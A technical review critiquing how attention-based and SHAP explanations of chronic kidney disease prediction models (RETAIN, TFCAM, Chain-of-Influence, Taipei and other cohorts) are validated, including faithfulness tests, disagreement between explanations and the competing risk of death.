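In *RETAIN* (2016), Choi, Bahadori and colleagues introduced the network that the new models build on. They trained it to predict heart failure from diagnosis, drug and procedure codes, using 3,884 patients who developed the disease and 28,903 who did not. RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.87, the same as an ordinary recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs), compared with 0.79 for logistic regression.

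RETAIN first converts the codes from each visit into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, by a simple weighted sum. Two recurrent networks then process the visits from the latest to the earliest. One gives each visit a single weight, $\alpha$. These weights are positive and add up to 1. The other gives each position in a visit's embedding a weight between −1 and 1, $\beta$, which determines how the individual codes count. RETAIN multiplies each embedding by both sets of weights, adds up the visits and converts the total into log-odds. The contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$ is therefore

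$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \, W(\beta_j \odot E_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

where $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if the code is present and 0 if not, $E_k$ is the code's embedding, $\odot$ multiplies two lists position by position, and $W$ holds the output weights. Apart from a constant, the contributions add up exactly to the log-odds. They resemble the terms of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, except that the coefficients change from patient to patient and from visit to visit.

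This formula holds the attention weights fixed, but changing a code in the record would also change the weights, which can alter the prediction considerably. In one of Choi and colleagues' experiments, entering a patient's visits in reverse order lowered the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%. The codes and their embeddings were identical, so the whole fall of 1.2 in log-odds came from the change in attention weights.

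They also added two heart drugs to the patient's record, which lowered the predicted risk to 21.7%. They took this as a sign that proper medication can help the patient, but it shows only that the model predicts a lower risk when the record includes those drugs.

### TFCAM and Chain-of-Influence

*No Black Box Anymore* (Li, Yao and Padman, March 2025) introduced the temporal-feature cross attention mechanism (TFCAM). *Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, October 2025) followed. Both models keep RETAIN's two kinds of weight but calculate them with LSTMs that process the record in both directions. They also add a transformer, a network in which every time step can draw information directly from every other. The time steps are the eight three-month intervals of the 24-month observation window, numbered $t_0$ to $t_7$.

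| Model | AUROC | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN, in the TFCAM study | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| TFCAM | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| RETAIN, in the Chain-of-Influence study | 0.930 | 0.671 | 0.760 | 0.600 |
| Standard transformer | 0.955 | 0.715 | 0.810 | 0.640 |
| Chain-of-Influence | 0.960 | 0.721 | 0.820 | 0.660 |

Li and Padman tested the models on 20% of the patients, which would include about 17 progressors. A recall of 0.60 means finding about ten of them, and 0.66 means finding eleven. The reported AUROC of Chain-of-Influence is 0.960 ± 0.009, but this range comes from training the model five times with different random starting values. With 17 progressors, the uncertainty from the choice of test patients is about ± 0.065, so the ranking of these models could easily change in another sample.

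The accuracy figures don't fit the cohort either. A model that flagged nobody would be right for 94% of these patients, and a model that is right about more than half of the patients it flags must have a higher accuracy than that. RETAIN's precision was 0.76, yet both studies report its accuracy as 92%. The test set may have had a larger share of progressors than the cohort, perhaps including artificial ones, or the figures may come from different thresholds.

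### The influence formula

Both studies claim to show how one feature influences another over time before affecting the prediction. They measure the influence of feature $i$ in interval $t$ on feature $j$ in a later interval $t'$ as

$$I_{(t,i)\to(t',j)} = C_{t,i}\; A_{t,t'}\; C_{t',j}$$

The first factor, $C_{t,i}$, is the local contribution of the earlier feature. Li and Padman calculate it as

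$$C_{t,i} = \alpha_t \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\, W_{k,i}\, X_{t,i}$$

where $X_{t,i}$ is the feature's value, $W_{k,i}$ is its weight in position $k$ of the embedding, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the interval and feature weights. The last factor, $C_{t',j}$, is the same quantity for the later feature. The middle factor, $A_{t,t'}$, is the transformer's attention weight between the two intervals, averaged over all its layers and over the attention calculations that run in parallel within each layer.

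The local contribution resembles RETAIN's formula but lacks the output weights, which in RETAIN determine whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. Suppose a feature adds 0.6 to each of two embedding positions, and the rest of the network uses the first to raise the risk and the second to lower it by the same amount. The feature then has no effect on the prediction, but its local contribution is 1.2 when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal 1.

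Now take a patient whose local contributions in interval $t_5$ are 0.9 for diabetes and 0.4 for eGFR. In $t_6$ they are 0.8 for the stage 5 code and 0.5 for age, and the attention weight between the two intervals is 0.3:

| Earlier feature | Later feature | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Stage 5 code | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.216 |
| Diabetes | Age | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.135 |
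| eGFR | Stage 5 code | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.096 |
| eGFR | Age | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.060 |

By this measure, diabetes influences the patient's age more than eGFR influences the stage 5 code. But diabetes cannot change anyone's age, whereas a low eGFR defines stage 5. The product is large whenever both features have large contributions and the attention weight between their intervals is high. Deleting the diabetes entry would not change the age that the network receives from the record. It might change how much weight age receives, but the formula does not measure that change. To measure it, a researcher would have to alter the first feature, rerun the model and check whether the second feature's contribution changed. Neither study reports doing this.

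The attention weight between two intervals is the same for every pair of features in them, so in the example diabetes has 2.25 times the influence of eGFR on every later feature. Li and Padman simplify their graphs by keeping only the strongest predecessors of each feature, but for a single patient, the same predecessors are strongest, by size, for every feature in the next interval. Each interval therefore contributes only one list of important features, even though the graph appears to show relationships between specific features.

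The signs are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues say a positive influence means that higher values of the first feature predict higher values of the second. In a similar graph, Li and Padman use red for links that raise risk and blue for protective ones. The product of two contributions is positive whenever they have the same sign, even if both are negative, so it supports neither reading. Some labels are ambiguous too. "FE" stands for fluid and electrolyte disorders in the first study, but the second study's feature list defines it as iron deficiency.

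Li and colleagues write that TFCAM reveals "potential causal pathways". Li and Padman, however, state as a limitation that their chains are "powerful statistical associations, not formal causal pathways". They are right to withdraw the causal claim, but "associations" is still too strong. An association between diabetes and age would mean that people with diabetes tend to be older or younger than people without it, and a product calculated for one patient cannot show that.

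Causal language also remains elsewhere in the second study. One patient's graph links the stage 5 code in $t_5$ to the same code in $t_6$ and $t_7$. Li and Padman describe this as a self-reinforcing chain in which each occurrence amplifies later disease. A simpler explanation is that stage 5 disease is usually permanent, so doctors keep entering the code.

### Different models, different rankings

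Diabetes was the most important feature in both RETAIN and TFCAM. The stage 4 and stage 5 codes, haemoglobin and the costs of care also ranked near the top in both models. eGFR ranked 14th in RETAIN but 6th in TFCAM and Chain-of-Influence. In the earlier study of these patients, the stage 5 code ranked first in XGBoost.

Li and colleagues take diabetes ranking first as confirmation of its established role in CKD, but the cohort data make that ranking more surprising. If the laboratory values are roughly normally distributed, haemoglobin alone would separate progressors from other patients with an AUROC of about 0.77, and eGFR alone with about 0.76. The stage 5 code alone would reach 0.64, and diabetes only 0.57. Overlap with the stage codes could explain why eGFR ranks low, but not why diabetes ranks first.

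The scoring method could favour permanent diagnoses over changing measurements. In their tests of Chain-of-Influence, Li and Padman score a feature by adding its positive and negative contributions over the eight intervals. Diabetes usually stays in the record once diagnosed, so its contributions can build up. If a laboratory value is above average in some intervals and below average in others, its contributions may largely cancel out. The published rankings have the same bias if they use the same sum.

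For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said that different methods often gave them conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The data scientists cared less about the exact scores than about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues used these concerns to define measures of agreement between explanations. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that also hold the same position.

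They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods tended to disagree more for data with more features and for more complex models. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

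Krishna and colleagues compared different methods on the same model, whereas RETAIN and TFCAM are different models. Both rankings could be faithful if TFCAM relies more on eGFR than RETAIN does. Li and colleagues prefer TFCAM's ranking because it better reflects the clinical significance of falling kidney function, which is a reason to hope the model relies more on eGFR but not evidence that it does. Applying SHAP to both networks would help separate differences between the models from differences between the methods. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, estimated that SHAP would need 300 hours for 137,778 hospital patients. At that rate, 1,422 patients would take about three hours.

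Later researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement or find its sources. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more closely. This could make explanations less confusing, but methods can agree and still be wrong. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) draws on medical imaging, where heatmaps from the same method were poorly reproducible across network designs. Even retraining the same design can change the explanation. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that networks trained from different random starting values had very different attention weights, especially on a diabetes task built from hospital records. Averaging several sets of model parameters made the attention weights more stable.

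Li and Padman trained each model five times but do not report how much the rankings varied. Their training data would have included about 55 of the 86 progressors. The model has 304 inputs (38 features in each of eight intervals), and the influence formula produces over 40,000 scores per patient. The cohort is large enough to show that progressors had lower eGFR and haemoglobin, because both averages differ by about one standard deviation, but it is too small to establish whether eGFR ranks 6th or 14th and far too small to support individual links between features. A more useful report would give the share of models retrained on resampled patients in which each feature reached the top five.

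### The deletion test

Li and Padman did test whether their scores match the model's behaviour. For patients in the test set, they ranked the features by their summed contributions, masked those at the top, middle or bottom of the ranking, and ran the model again. They did the same for time intervals, ranked by attention weight. The table gives the average change in the model's output for the kidney patients, in log-odds and ignoring direction, with 95% confidence intervals:

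| Masked inputs | Top of ranking | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.06 |
| 3 features | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| 5 features | 1.43 ± 0.09 | 0.63 ± 0.05 | 0.31 ± 0.03 |
| 1 interval | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.17 ± 0.05 | 0.08 ± 0.01 |
| 3 intervals | 0.89 ± 0.06 | 0.36 ± 0.06 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |

For a patient with a predicted risk of 6%, a change of 0.51 would move the prediction up to 9.6% or down to 3.7%. A change of 0.11 would move it only to 6.7% or 5.4%. The order was the same in a second dataset of 65,366 intensive care patients, where masking one feature changed the output by 0.47, 0.19 or 0.10.

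This is real evidence of faithfulness. If the scores were unrelated to the model's calculation, masking the top feature should have had no more effect than masking one at the bottom. But the test is coarse. It compares the extremes of the ranking with the middle, so it cannot show whether the 6th feature matters more than the 14th. It also ignores the direction of each effect, so it doesn't check whether the scores have the right signs. Li and Padman did not run the test on rankings from SHAP or RETAIN, which might have done as well or better. The test also covers only the interval weights and local contributions, not the influence scores that distinguish their model from RETAIN.

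The scoring method may account for part of the result. Li and Padman do not specify what replaces a masked value. If they used zero, the average for a normalised laboratory result, masking changes extreme values the most. The local contribution is also larger for extreme values, because the formula multiplies by the value itself. The scores could therefore predict the effect of masking fairly well even if the attention weights were uninformative. Ranking features by their distance from the average would be a useful control.

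Masking also creates impossible patient records. The study's feature list defines stage 5 as an eGFR below 15, so masking the code alone can leave a patient with an eGFR of 12 and no stage 5 disease. Masking a whole interval can make diabetes disappear for three months and then return. The model was not trained on such records, because the researchers had filled in every missing value before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effect of changing the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. The deletion test gives some support for the first condition, but the kidney model does not appear to meet the second.

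Overlapping features can also make an explanation pass one test and fail another. For example, a model might predict high risk for any patient with a low eGFR or a stage 5 code. If a patient has both, an explanation that names only eGFR fails a deletion test, because the code keeps the prediction high when eGFR is masked. The same explanation passes a sufficiency test, which keeps only the named feature and checks whether the prediction survives. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that researchers should justify their choice of test by what the explanation is for. A doctor would need the deletion test to learn whether a laboratory error could have caused an alarm, and the sufficiency test to learn whether the eGFR result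 alone would have raised it.

Other tests avoid unrealistic patients. The remove-and-retrain benchmark, ROAR, deletes the supposedly important features from all the data and trains a new model. If accuracy hardly falls, the features were not essential, but the retrained model is not the one a doctor would use. *CVTA* (2026), a study of another time-series model, leaves the patient's data unchanged and sets the largest attention weights to zero. Removing the three variables with the most attention clearly increased the prediction error. The same test would be easy to run on Chain-of-Influence.

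None of these tests establishes causation, as Li and Padman acknowledge about theirs. Masking diabetes removes it from the patient's record, but the patient still has the disease and any kidney damage it has caused.

### Is attention explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas mainly on networks that classify text. In one example, a network gave a film review a score of 0.01 (strongly negative), with most of its attention on the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same score.

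Two of Jain and Wallace's tasks used hospital discharge notes, one to identify diabetes and the other to tell acute from chronic anaemia. They compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each input. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.38 to 0.47 for LSTMs that process text in both directions and 0.68 to 0.81 for a simpler network that handles each word separately. They suggest that LSTMs mix information from the whole text into each position, so the weight on a word also applies to information from other words.

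The diabetes task was a partial exception. When a note indicated diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction substantially, probably because a few words were enough to identify the disease. Kidney records contain similarly strong indicators, such as the stage 5 code, so the attention weights may be more informative for patients whose records include one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights but left the rest of the trained network unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They found such networks, but the new weights did poorly in a simple diagnostic model,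 which suggests that the original weights had captured something useful about the task. They also proposed checking how much the weights vary between training runs and whether a network with equal attention weights does as well.

Li and Padman ran a test similar to the equal-weights check. The AUROC of Chain-of-Influence fell from 0.960 to 0.910 without the interval weights, and to 0.895 without the feature weights. This suggests that the weights improve prediction, but the reduced models may have been poorly tuned, because Chain-of-Influence scored 0.875 with only its transformer left, while the standard transformer in the same study scored 0.955.

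The criticisms in this debate apply less to *RETAIN* than to its successors. Each of its embeddings contains only the codes from one visit, and its recurrent networks only calculate the weights. Chain-of-Influence applies its interval weights after eight transformer layers have mixed information from all the intervals, so a high weight on $t_7$ may partly reflect data from $t_0$. The deletion test partly addresses this concern, because masking the data from high-weight intervals changed the prediction most.

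The pattern of weights over time is still easy to overinterpret. Li and colleagues found that the average weights for progressors and for other patients cross at around $t_4$, and suggest that this may be a useful time for intervention. But each patient's weights in RETAIN add up to 1, so if progressors have higher average weights in the later intervals, they must have lower ones earlier, and the two averages have to cross somewhere.

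*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to find out which inputs mattered when other methods exist for that purpose. Fan and colleagues partly answered this by comparing six methods on hospital records. The most faithful method combined attention weights with gradients. It beat SHAP in five of six comparisons and ran about 15 times faster than the next best method. They did not test attention weights alone, which the kidney studies use. Attention can therefore be part of a good explanation, but the weights need to be combined with information about how the output responds to the inputs.

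### Agreement with nephrologists

Both kidney studies cite specialists' opinions in support of their explanations. Li and colleagues write that they consulted nephrologists about whether the important features matched clinical knowledge, but they do not report how many nephrologists they consulted, what they showed them or what the nephrologists answered. Li and Padman report that their "collaborating nephrologists" agreed that the first interval and the last ones carry the strongest signal. They give no further details, and the nephrologists, as collaborators, were not independent judges.

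The nephrologists' reasoning, as Li and Padman report it, also fits the data poorly. They viewed the last intervals as a phase of accelerated decline just before kidney failure, but progressors in this cohort reached kidney failure an average of almost three years after the observation window ended.

This kind of agreement tests plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to a reader. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) attributes the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. A nephrologist can say whether diabetes and stage 5 disease are sensible risk factors, but cannot tell from a chart whether the network used them. Almost any list with those features near the top would seem reasonable, including both RETAIN's and TFCAM's,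 even though the two disagree about eGFR.

Expert review is more informative when it can expose a fault. In *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018), the researchers examined one intensive care patient with a physician's help and noticed that a version of RETAIN gave weight to blood pressure readings that were all normal. They suspected that the model had fitted noise. They may be right, but normal blood pressure can also be a good reason to predict a lower risk, and one patient is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

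A blinded check would need false explanations to compare with the real ones. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) does this for medical images by testing whether a heatmap overlaps the marked abnormality more than it overlaps shifted and randomly placed boxes. It also covers parts of the image to see whether the prediction changes. Every medical vision-language model in the study failed at least one of the three tests, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all.

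For the kidney models, nephrologists from outside the project could first write down which features and intervals they expect to matter for each patient. They would then see two unlabelled influence graphs for that patient, one from the trained model and one from a network trained on shuffled outcomes, and pick the one they thought came from the trained model. The sample should include patients for whom the model was wrong. With 20 patients, a nephrologist who was guessing would have about a 2% chance of picking correctly 15 or more times. A high score would show that the model's graphs contain recognisable medical information, but showing that they describe its calculation would require a separate test on the model.

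## Explaining kidney failure and death in hospital cohorts

The training data for the Carnegie Mellon models included only 86 progressors, and the researchers could not confirm which patients had died. The Taipei study by Chen and colleagues had 649 progressors and predicted both kidney failure and death in the same patients, with a SHAP ranking for each outcome. Comparing the two rankings shows how an explanation changes with the outcome.

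### The Taipei cohort

Taipei Veterans General Hospital treated the 29,677 patients between 2011 and 2021. All had an eGFR below 60, and their median age was 79. During follow-up, 2.2% reached kidney failure and 12.2% died. The models used 69 features from the hospital's records, including laboratory results, drugs, blood pressure and a few diagnoses.

Chen and colleagues compared a random forest, three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and a stacking model, which combines the other four. The test set had 5,936 patients, of whom 130 developed kidney failure and 726 died.

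| Model | Kidney failure, AUROC | Kidney failure, AUPRC | Death, AUROC | Death, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.213 | 0.770 | 0.348 |
| Stacking | 0.890 | 0.216 | 0.774 | 0.356 |
| Random forest | 0.885 | 0.189 | 0.768 | 0.333 |
| LightGBM | 0.872 | 0.190 | 0.768 | 0.342 |
| CatBoost | 0.839 | 0.172 | 0.752 | 0.330 |

The models ranked patients more accurately by risk of kidney failure than by risk of death, but their AUPRC for kidney failure was lower because kidney failure was much rarer. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.02 for kidney failure and 0.12 for death.

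In a separate analysis with fixed horizons, a random survival forest, which also uses the time to each event, had an AUROC of 0.827 at two years and 0.817 at five. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation had AUROCs of 0.720 and 0.681, far below its usual performance. The forest had the advantage of being trained on data from the same hospital. The comparison also left out patients without a urine ACR. Doctors may order that test mainly for patients they already worry about, which would make the remaining patients harder to tell apart.

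### What a high-risk flag means

An AUPRC of about 0.21 means that precision, averaged over the possible thresholds, is about 21%. The precision at any one threshold can be quite different. If the scores of progressors and other patients follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.894 implies roughly these results in the test set:

| Share of progressors caught | Patients flagged | True progressors among them | Precision |
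|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 290 | 65 | 22% |
| 80% | 1,140 | 104 | 9% |

Most flagged patients would therefore not reach kidney failure during follow-up, although their risk would be four to ten times the average. A flag may be reason enough to order another urine test, but it is a poor reason to start planning dialysis. A SHAP chart for a flagged patient looks equally convincing whether or not the flag is correct, because it explains only the model's score.

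As in the Carnegie Mellon studies, the labels don't cover a fixed time period, so the output is not a two-year or five-year risk. Some deaths may also be missing, since the death data came from the hospital's own records. A death rate of 12% is low for patients with a median age of 79, unless many had short follow-up.

Chen and colleagues balanced the training data with SMOTE, which blends real progressors' records into artificial ones. Their setting would have added about 20,400 artificial progressors to the 519 real ones, multiplying the odds of kidney failure in the training data by 40. They nevertheless report that predicted and observed risks agreed overall. One possible reason is that the model learned to recognise the artificial records. It could do so because blending a patient who takes a drug with one who doesn't can give a drug-use value of 0.4, which no real patient has. If it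 did, some of the attributions may describe how real and artificial patients differ.

### Two rankings for the same patients

Chen and colleagues applied SHAP to the XGBoost model for each outcome. The table gives each feature's rank by mean absolute SHAP value and the direction of its effect on the prediction where they describe it.

| Feature | Kidney failure | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1st, higher raises risk | Not listed in the key to the top 20 |
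| Haemoglobin | 2nd, lower raises risk | 1st, lower raises risk |
| Urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio | 3rd, higher raises risk | Top 20 |
| Urine protein-to-creatinine ratio | 4th, higher raises risk | Top 20 |
| Blood albumin | 5th, lower raises risk | Just below the top five |
| Loop diuretic | Below the top five | 2nd, use raises risk |
| Age | Below the top five | 3rd, older raises risk |
| Systolic blood pressure | Top 20 | 4th, lower raises risk |
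| Cancer | Below the top five | 5th, presence raises risk |

The kidney failure ranking consists largely of kidney tests, while the death ranking reflects general health. *Prediction of ESRD and Death Among People With CKD*, a 2010 study of 382 patients in Birmingham, found a similar difference without machine learning. Creatinine, phosphate, urine albumin and female sex predicted kidney failure, whereas age, smoking and two blood markers of heart strain or damage predicted death. A 30% lower eGFR was associated with three times the rate of kidney failure but only 1.3 times the rate of death.

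Low haemoglobin ranks high among the predictors of both kidney failure and death, perhaps for different reasons. Failing kidneys make less erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so anaemia can be a sign of advanced kidney disease. It can also come from inflammation, poor nutrition or cancer, which shorten life in other ways.

Blood pressure is the feature most likely to mislead a doctor. In the CRIC model, higher systolic pressure raised the predicted risk of kidney failure, whereas in Taipei lower pressure raised the predicted risk of death. Chen and colleagues suggest that low pressure reflects frailty, a weak heart or malnutrition. A doctor who took the attribution as advice might let an older patient's pressure rise, although in SPRINT the participants with CKD who had the lower target died less often. Attributions for loop diuretics, strong drugs that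 remove excess fluid, can mislead too. Doctors prescribe these drugs for fluid overload, so a positive attribution probably reflects the illness being treated.

### When death counts as "no kidney failure"

The Taipei kidney failure model, like the Carnegie Mellon models, counts patients who die before their kidneys fail as non-progressors, so a condition that kills patients early can appear to lower the risk of kidney failure.

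Suppose that heart failure slightly speeds up kidney disease. Each year, kidney failure occurs at a rate of 0.05 per person without heart failure and 0.06 with it. The death rates are 0.05 and 0.30. With constant rates $h_k$ for kidney failure and $h_d$ for death, the probability of reaching kidney failure by year $t$ is

$$F_k(t) = \frac{h_k}{h_k+h_d}\left(1-e^{-(h_k+h_d)\,t}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the probability that either kidney failure or death has happened, and the fraction is the share of those events that are kidney failure. The five-year probability of kidney failure is 19.7% without heart failure and 13.9% with it. Heart failure raises the rate of kidney failure by a fifth, but 70% of patients with heart failure die before their kidneys fail, so fewer of them develop kidney failure.

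Researchers handle these deaths in different ways, and each gives a different picture of the same patients:

| Treatment of patients who die first | Five-year figure without heart failure | With heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Label them "no kidney failure" | 19.7% | 13.9% |
| Censor them at death | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Exclude them from the study | 24.5% | 45.7% |
| Predict kidney failure or death as one outcome | 39.3% | 83.5% |

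Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no models follow the first row, and the Kidney Failure Risk Equation follows the second. *Development and implementation of patient-level prediction models of end-stage renal disease* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) follows the third. Its model for people with type 2 diabetes includes patients who did not reach kidney failure only if they were observed for five years, which excludes those who died earlier. *Machine-learning-based Web system for the prediction of chronic kidney disease progression* (Kanda, Epureanu and colleagues, 2023) uses the combined outcome. This avoids counting a death as a success, but an attribution cannot show which of the two events a feature made more likely.

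SHAP would report whichever pattern the model learned. If half the reference population had heart failure, the SHAP value for heart failure would be −2.9 percentage points in a model that followed the first row and +10.6 in one that followed the third. In a model predicting death for the same patients, it would be +24.9, which is the figure a doctor most needs to see beside the −2.9.

### What competing-risk models change

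*Regression methods for investigating risk factors of chronic kidney disease outcomes*, a 2014 review, names two common methods for competing risks. One fits a separate Cox model to each event and then combines them. In the example, heart failure would have a hazard ratio of 1.2 for kidney failure and 6 for death, and the combined models would give the correct five-year risk of 13.9%. The other, the Fine-Gray model, keeps patients who die in the group that has not reached kidney failure, which links each feature directly to the probability of kidney failure. It would give heart failure a ratio of about 0.7 for kidney failure.

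Both ratios are correct. The 1.2 describes how fast the kidneys fail in patients who are still alive, and the 0.7 describes how many patients will eventually need dialysis. The choice of model can also change which risk factors are identified. In *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, a 2013 study of 449 dialysis patients, older age and earlier haemodialysis predicted a first abdominal infection in the cause-specific model. In the Fine-Gray model, the predictors were older age and female sex.

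*Accounting for the Competing Risk of Death to Predict Kidney Failure* (Al-Wahsh, Tangri and colleagues, 2021) compared standard Cox regression with competing-risk models in 14,619 Canadians with grade G4 chronic kidney disease. Their predictions were similar for the first two years. At five years, the Fine-Gray competing-risk model correctly reclassified 14.8% of patients whom the standard model had put in the wrong risk category, and it misclassified no one whom the standard model had classified correctly. The predictions differed most in older patients and those with other illnesses.

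A validation study can miss this problem if it also censors deaths. In *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*, Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021) tested the Kidney Failure Risk Equation in 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced CKD. When they censored deaths, the equation's five-year calibration looked excellent. When they accounted for deaths, its predictions were about 10 percentage points too high on average. In the tenth of patients at highest risk, the equation predicted that 81% would reach kidney failure, but 58% did.

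A competing-risk model corrects the risk estimate, but SHAP would still give heart failure a negative attribution (−2.9 points) because heart failure does lower the five-year probability of dialysis in the example. The model is more useful because it also estimates the risk of death. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) describes CifSHAP, which gives each feature a separate attribution for each event at each point in time. In the example, the one-year risk of kidney failure is 5.0% with heart failure and 4.8% without it, because few patients have died yet. CifSHAP would therefore show heart failure slightly raising the risk of kidney failure at first and lowering it later, while greatly increasing the risk of death.

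### Changing the index date

The type 2 diabetes model is older, but its study included a check that few kidney studies report. Wang and colleagues used records of 19,159 patients at a South Korean hospital, of whom 1,583 reached kidney failure. They randomly picked one of each patient's many visits as the index date, the start of the five-year prediction period. This choice can change both the features and the label. For example, a patient who reaches kidney failure in 2015 is a progressor if the index date is in 2012 but not if it is in 2008.

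They drew the dates three times, trained XGBoost on three splits of each resulting cohort, and calculated the range and standard deviation of each feature's rank. Creatinine, blood albumin, urine ACR, a score for other illnesses, eGFR and days on insulin ranked high. On the stability of these ranks, they write that the top features "did not show much distinction from those with other ranks", which is hard to interpret. It could mean that the top ranks were no more stable than the others, which would be a reason to distrust their exact order.

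Three draws are too few to estimate well how much a rank varies. All three used the same hospital, so they could not show whether the ranking depends on that hospital's patients or testing habits. Some of the ranking also follows from the definition of the outcome, which included an eGFR below 15. eGFR is calculated from creatinine, so creatinine should rank near the top.

The model's AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.942 for logistic regression. The gap is small enough that the researchers could have used the regression's coefficients as the explanation and checked their stability in the same way.

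### A model that updates over time

A doctor following a patient gets new results at each visit, so they do not have to choose one index date. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Kidney Failure Prediction Model* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes KFDeep, which updates its prediction at each visit. It predicts kidney failure within a year, using the same variables as the eight-variable Kidney Failure Risk Equation. The network is an LSTM that accounts for the time between visits. It splits its memory into long-term and short-term parts and divides the short-term part by the number of months since the last visit, so about a sixth of it remains after six months.

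Ma and colleagues developed the model using data from 4,587 patients in Yinzhou, in eastern China. Its AUROC was 0.931 there and 0.814, 0.843 and 0.936 in three other Chinese cohorts. In Yinzhou, the AUROC was 0.880 for a Cox model that used each patient's latest results and 0.902 for an LSTM that ignored the gaps between visits. Ma and colleagues did not treat death as a competing event, but this omission matters less over one year than over five.

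They used SHAP to explain the model, and it ranked urine ACR and eGFR highest. The ranking is by variable, so it doesn't show whether a prediction depended on the latest eGFR or on its fall since last year, even though the model's main advantage over the equation is that it uses trends. They also grouped patients by the network's internal values and found three clusters, in which 2.1%, 7.8% and 25.5% of patients had stage 4 or 5 disease. Finally, they plotted one patient's prediction over time, which rose as eGFR fell.

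The researchers also published the network's weights as formulas, which they say makes it "fully interpretable". Anyone can use the formulas to reproduce a prediction, but they contain about 1,850 numbers, too many for a doctor to work out how a lower ACR would change the prediction without running the model again.

The displayed risk needs its own explanation because the published code first converts the network's output to an approximate percentile rank. An output just above 3.4% becomes 0.90, and an output of 50% becomes 0.95. A doctor who reads 0.90 as a 90% chance of kidney failure could start dialysis preparations for a patient who will probably not need dialysis that year. A SHAP chart of the network's output would not reveal the mistake, because the conversion happens afterwards.

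### Agreement with the literature

All three studies cite existing medical knowledge to support their explanations. Chen and colleagues cite 19 papers when discussing their leading features. Wang and colleagues write that their risk factors "are well-known, which means our model is clinically explainable". However, they had added blood albumin to the model because earlier studies linked it to kidney failure, so it was already a well-known risk factor before they trained the model.

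This check against earlier research can hardly fail, because researchers choose features that doctors already measure in kidney patients, and most of these have been studied in many papers. The direction of a feature's effect is usually easy to justify too. Chen and colleagues attribute the link between low blood pressure and death to frailty, but if high pressure had raised the predicted risk, they could have cited damage to the heart and arteries. Even a feature with no earlier support can count as a success, because it can be presented as a discovery. *A SuperLearner approach for predicting diabetic kidney disease upon the initial diagnosis* (2025), for example, presents white cell count and urine pH as new predictive markers.

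Suppose supporting citations can be found for 95% of correct rankings and 90% of misleading ones. A reader who initially gave a ranking a 50% chance of being correct should raise that only to 51% after seeing the citations. If a different check passed 80% of correct rankings and 10% of misleading ones, a pass should raise the probability from 50% to 89%.

Some of Ma and colleagues' checks have the same weakness. Almost any model with eGFR as an input would produce a prediction that rises as eGFR falls. They also tested whether the output was statistically related to each of the model's eight inputs, but many bad models would pass that test too.

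### Checks that could fail

Before fitting the model, researchers can write down predictions that would distinguish between explanations. If loop diuretics rank second as a predictor of death in the Taipei cohort because they indicate heart failure, their attribution should shrink when researchers add a heart failure diagnosis, which was not among the 69 features. If it stays the same, the explanation is probably wrong. Predicting only that creatinine will rank high for kidney failure would test very little.

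In a second check, the researchers copy each column of the data, shuffle each copy among patients and train the model on the original and shuffled columns together. The shuffled columns have realistic values but no connection to the patients' outcomes. If a real feature ranks below several shuffled ones, its rank is no better than noise. In the Taipei study, this check could also expose a problem with SMOTE. If the researchers added the shuffled columns before creating the artificial patients, and shuffled yes-or-no features then rose in the ranking, the model would probably be using the impossible in-between values that SMOTE creates.

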